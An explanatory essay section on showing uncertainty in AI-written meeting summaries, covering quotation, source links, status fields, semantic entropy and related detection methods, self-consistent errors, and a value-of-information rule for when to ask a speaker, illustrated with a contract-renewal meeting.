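### Why one confidence score is not enough

Some software gives each statement a confidence score. If all four doubtful points in the contract meeting scored 70%, a reader would not know whether to replay the audio, ask the manager, wait for legal or open the transcript. A reader might also see a 99% score and think the decision was nearly certain, when the program was 99% confident that the manager said "probably".

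Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which is ambiguous because it doesn't name a sport. A question about an obscure fact can be clear even if the model doesn't know the answer. They argue that a model should ask for clarification when the question is ambiguous, and hedge or search when it lacks the knowledge.

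*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores predicted models' wrong answers better when combined with information about whether the question was ambiguous. This held for every model and dataset in the study, though all the questions were in English.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division too crude for language models. It is also too crude for records of speech, because it has no obvious place for a speaker who hasn't decided.

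### Quoting the operative words

The simplest protection is to quote the words that determine what a reader should do. In the manager's remark, these include "probably", "hold off", "unless" and "by Friday". The rest of the discussion can be paraphrased.

Quotation also makes checking easier, because a program can search the transcript for the exact words and reject the draft if they are missing, without relying on another model's judgement. This would catch an invented quotation but not a transcription error, which would appear in both texts.

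An exact quotation can still mislead if the summary omits what came next. "Cancel the June order" is an accurate quotation even if the speaker added "Actually, no, leave it" a moment later. The summariser has to read on to see whether anyone qualified or withdrew the remark.

### Linking each line to its source

A source link connects a line in the summary to the transcript passage it is based on. One way to produce links is to number the segments of the transcript and have the model list the segments that support each sentence. A program can then confirm that those segments exist and contain any quoted words. Deciding whether they support the sentence is harder and needs a person or an AI judge.

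Links save the reader from searching. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence was the slowest part of checking summaries by hand. They built a tool that highlighted likely evidence in the document when an annotator selected a summary sentence. They did not report how much time it saved, but the benefit should be larger for a 50-page asylum interview than for a news article.

Each link in the summary should open the transcript passage with some of the surrounding conversation, so that the reader can see whether anyone retracted the statement or objected to it. Links can't show what the summary left out. A list of the transcript passages that the summary doesn't refer to would partly solve this, though most of them would be greetings and digressions.

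People may not open the links they are given, since many who search the web seem to stop at the AI summary. An institution could have its software log which links its staff open before they act. If staff almost never open them, the links are not evidence that anyone checked the summary.

### Separate fields for status

A summary can also carry the force of a statement in a field of its own, with a short list of permitted values:

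- **Proposed:** someone suggested it, and the group has not agreed.
- **Decided:** the people with authority agreed to it.
- **Withdrawn:** the speaker or the group took it back.
- **Unclear:** the source does not settle which of the others applies.

"Conditional" works better as a separate field, because both proposals and decisions can be conditional. The manager's remark would have the status "proposed", the condition "unless legal clears the clause" and the deadline "Friday". Other fields can record the speaker and the person who can settle the matter.

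A mark of uncertainty is harder to lose in a separate field than in the wording of a sentence, because software can copy the field unchanged while a model rewrites the text around it. An AI agent can similarly keep its user's constraints in a separate list. When Hu had models compress notes for an agent's memory, between 36% and 90% of the notes lost the fact that a claim was unverified.

Fixed values are also easier to compare than hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for finding hedges in models' answers, with examples ranging from "there's a chance" to "all signs point to". Two readers could easily disagree about which is stronger. Models may not hedge at all. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) cites earlier work that found that they tend not to express confidence in words.

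Fields allow automatic checks too. A program can reject an item marked "decided" if it has no link to a passage in which people agreed. Purchasing software could prevent a contract from lapsing while the status is "proposed". When someone withdraws an order, the program can change the order's status and keep the entry, so that a colleague who saw the earlier version learns that it was withdrawn.

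A model usually chooses the status, and it can choose wrongly. The options must include "unclear", because a model limited to the other three will guess. A wrong label may also do more damage than a wrong word, since other software can act on the label immediately.

### Comparing several summaries

Software can look for doubtful points by summarising the same transcript several times. Because models generate text with some randomness, the summaries will differ, and a difference in meaning suggests that the point needs checking.

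The best-known version of this method is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), building on earlier work, described it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They designed it for questions and answers:

1. A model answers the same question several times, ten in the main tests.
2. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, so is the other.
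3. A program calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

Suppose a program writes ten summaries of the manager's remark. Six read "the team won't renew unless legal clears the clause by Friday", three read "the team won't renew", and one reads "the team will wait before signing":

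−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The result would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and about 2.30 if each meant something different. The entailment test has to work in both directions. "The team won't renew" entails "the team won't renew unless legal clears the clause", but the reverse is false, so a two-way test puts the two versions in different groups. A one-way test could merge them and miss that one version dropped the condition.

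Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A version that compared wording instead of meaning scored 0.69.

These results may not carry over to summaries. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models that could read them made too few errors to study, whereas a summariser always has its source. Grouping answers by meaning also requires judging how much detail matters. In one test, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched. The exact day probably didn't matter there, but it would matter for a contract deadline.

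### Later versions of the method

A summary makes many claims, and two good summaries may differ only because they include different facts. Researchers have therefore moved towards scoring one claim at a time. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways of doing this. The simplest takes a claim from one text, estimates how strongly each of the other samples supports it, and averages the results:

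Score = (support from sample 1 + ... + support from sample m) ÷ m

If five other summaries support "the decision is not to renew" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the claim scores 0.30, the average, and is worth checking. This method did as well as or better than more complicated ones, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

Bouchard and colleagues also found that leaving out low-scoring claims made long answers more accurate. Doing this in a record would be risky, because the disputed claim may be the one that matters most. Keeping such claims and marking them as uncertain would be better.

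One of the methods tested collects every distinct claim from all the samples. Such a list could reveal omissions in summaries. If nine out of ten summaries mention the Friday deadline, the list would show that the tenth left it out.

Other researchers have changed the scoring. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw scores a model computes before it turns them into probabilities, and reports better detection where semantic entropy fails. This requires access to the model's internals. *IUQ* (2026) assigns lower confidence to claims that follow an inconsistent one, and became more accurate with more samples. *AGSC* (2026) groups parts of a long text by meaning before combining their scores.

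Most of this work tests answers to factual questions or short biographies, so it doesn't show how well the methods would find a dropped condition in a meeting summary. Summarising a long transcript ten times also takes about ten times the computing. An organisation could reduce this by resampling only the parts about decisions, orders and money.

### Errors that every sample shares

Comparison can't reveal an error that all the samples contain. If all ten summaries omit "probably", they agree perfectly and the entropy is 0.

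This could happen often. In the *EAIR* tests, about 94% of first summaries erased a manager's hedge. If ten summaries each had that chance of erasing it, independently, the chance that all ten would do so is:

0.94^10 ≈ 0.54

The method would then find no disagreement about the hedge in more than half of cases. The true share would probably be higher, because some hedges are easier to lose than others.

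Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used factual questions to measure the problem. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and as its most likely answer. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when a model's wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the errors were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing. Larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that varied between samples, but made about as many self-consistent errors.

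Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question is only a weak sign that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model and had no source to read, so the 48% figure is not an error rate for summaries.

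Detection may also be less reliable in long texts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for invented claims that directly followed another invented claim, which made the later ones harder to detect. The models were small and wrote from memory. The problem may matter less for summaries, where errors don't seem to follow one another in this way.

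Using different models should help, but it is unclear how much. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a model from another developer. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that when two models both get a question wrong on the HELM benchmark, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. The two studies measure different things, and two models are more likely to pick the same wrong answer if there are only a few to choose from.

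Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, took two samples from each of five models instead of ten samples from one. They added the variation within a model to its disagreement with the others. Across ten tasks, including summarisation, this combined measure detected errors better than variation within one model did. Disagreement between models was most informative when a question had a single right answer. Two sound summaries can differ in what they include, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence of an error.

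Asking for the same content in two different forms may also make errors less likely to match. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% of the time if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. For a meeting summary, one model could write the prose and another could fill in the status fields. A mismatch, such as "will not renew" in the prose and "proposed" in the status field, would then need to be checked.

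### Comparing readings instead of answers

Summaries may also differ because the source is ambiguous or because the model lost track of a clear statement. Nahum and colleagues try to isolate ambiguity by asking a model to list the possible meanings of a question instead of answering it. Their program then groups equivalent meanings and calculates the entropy of the groups.

They have good reason to leave out the answers. "What is the tallest building in the world?" has several meanings, depending on whether a spire counts, but they may all have the same answer today. Similarly, in the contract meeting, nobody should sign today whether "hold off" means "let it lapse" or "wait before signing". A program that compared only today's actions would find no disagreement between the two readings, although they lead to very different results after 30 June.

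In tests, the method recognised ambiguous questions better than other methods did, and its output was 4 to 26 times shorter. But its AUROC was only 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers. The AI judges that Ding and colleagues tested also had trouble recognising ambiguity. Software that offers both readings only when it notices an ambiguity will therefore often miss ambiguities.

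### When to ask the speaker

The speaker can explain what "hold off" meant, but has to stop work to do it. A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a misreading is greater than the cost of the question:

Ask if p × L > c

Here p is the chance of a misreading, L is the cost of acting on it, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the procurement officer has misunderstood the manager, that undoing the mistake would take 200 minutes of staff time, and that a question would take 5 minutes:

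0.15 × 200 = 30 minutes, which is more than 5

The officer should ask. At these costs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2.5%, so a rough estimate of that chance is enough.

The rule comes from a branch of decision theory called the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general form to AI agents. An agent lists the possible answers to a question and works out the best action after each. It then compares the expected result with that of acting immediately:

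Value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks a question if the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. If no answer would change what the agent does, that value is zero, however uncertain the agent is.

Many systems ask for clarification whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. An 85% chance of being right may be enough for choosing a meeting room but not for ending a contract. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

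People can also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember users' preferences, adds the error rate of the answer, ε, to the rule. In the units of the contract example:

Ask if p × L > c + ε × L

If the manager's answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the right-hand side is 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 15 minutes. Asking is still worthwhile, but the chance of a misreading now has to be above 7.5%. *CAPTURE* proves a mathematical result and doesn't measure how accurate people's answers are.

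### Sharing one person's attention

One five-minute question takes up little of a manager's day, but 40 would take 200 minutes. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. They separately count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to each task.

In their model, an agent can search existing records before or after it asks. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

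pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.5 and α is 0.6, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to about 17% after one failure and 8% after two. So it may be sensible to search the manager's emails once, but probably not a third time.

Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. They also show that the order in which a person should answer depends on all the waiting questions together. In 864 simulated cases, their method reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The method assumes that every answer is correct and that the system already knows how likely a search is to succeed.

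A question about an unclear remark should include the option "I haven't decided". A manager can answer "Did you mean that we should let the contract lapse, or wait before signing?" in seconds, but with only those two options, the question may force a decision the manager wasn't ready to make. The record should keep the original remark and add the reply as a new, dated statement, in case the manager has changed their mind since.

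### When readers ignore the marks

A mark is useful only if it changes what readers do. General labels such as "written by AI" seem to have little effect, as the car-accident experiment suggested. A mark on one sentence may work better because it shows readers which point is in doubt and can include advice on what to do about it.

Frequent warnings lose their effect if most are false alarms. Suppose 15 of 1,000 sentences contain an error, roughly the rate that Asgari and colleagues found for additions to clinical notes. A detector that catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct sentences would flag about 10 errors and 98 correct sentences. A doctor who checked every flag would find an error in about one of every 11 flagged sentences, and might soon stop checking. Hospitals already have this problem with prescribing software, whose alerts doctors often dismiss.

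A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. It may be better to flag only the sentences that could change an action, using the same calculation as for questions. The system would then flag a doubtful allergy but not a doubtful account of the patient's holiday.

### The contract meeting as a marked record

The original summary gave the contract's end date and the discount, then "Decision: contract will not be renewed" and Priya's task. A marked version could look like this:

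| Item | Status | Record | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | Reported by the manager | The contract ends on 30 June | 02:10 |
| Discount | Reported by the manager | The supplier has offered 5% | 02:25 |
| Notice period | Inaudible | Blank. The manager gave a number | 02:40 |
| Renewal | Proposed by the manager; no decision | "let's probably hold off on renewing unless legal clears the clause by Friday." "Hold off" could mean letting the contract lapse or waiting to sign | 03:05 |
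| Legal advice | Planned | Priya will contact legal today | 03:20 |

*AI draft, not yet approved. If this summary and the recording differ about what someone said, the recording prevails.*

The procurement officer can now see that there is no decision to act on, that the question may close on Friday, and that someone needs to find out the notice period.

The note at the end works like the clause in a translated contract specifying which language version prevails. It names the recording rather than a transcript because a transcript can contain errors. The note covers only what people said, not what they meant or agreed. Once the board approves its minutes, it should state whether they replace the draft as the authoritative record.

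Such a clause is worthless if the company deletes the recording or the reader can't open it. It also doesn't protect a supplier who loses the contract before anyone compares the summary with the recording. A careless company could even use the clause to excuse poor summaries, by blaming readers for not checking an hour of audio.

### The cost in length

One objection is that people want summaries because they are short, and the marked record is more than three times as long as the original 25 words. If every line of every summary had a quotation, two readings and a link, many people would skim the summaries or ask another model to summarise them, which might remove the marks.

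Most of the extra length, including the quotation and the second reading, can sit behind the link until a reader needs it. The top line could be "Renewal: undecided. The manager suggests holding off unless legal clears the clause by Friday." That is eight words longer than the false decision it replaces and adds about two seconds of reading. If 20 people read it, they spend 40 more seconds in total, far less than the expected loss of 30 minutes from a 15% risk of misreading.

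The objection is stronger for long and difficult sources. An asylum interview may contain dozens of uncertain dates and ambiguous phrases, and an official can't weigh them all from a one-page summary. Showing only the most important ones would again leave the selection to the model. For the parts of an interview that decide the claim, an index like the one suggested in the legal opinion would be more useful than a heavily marked summary.
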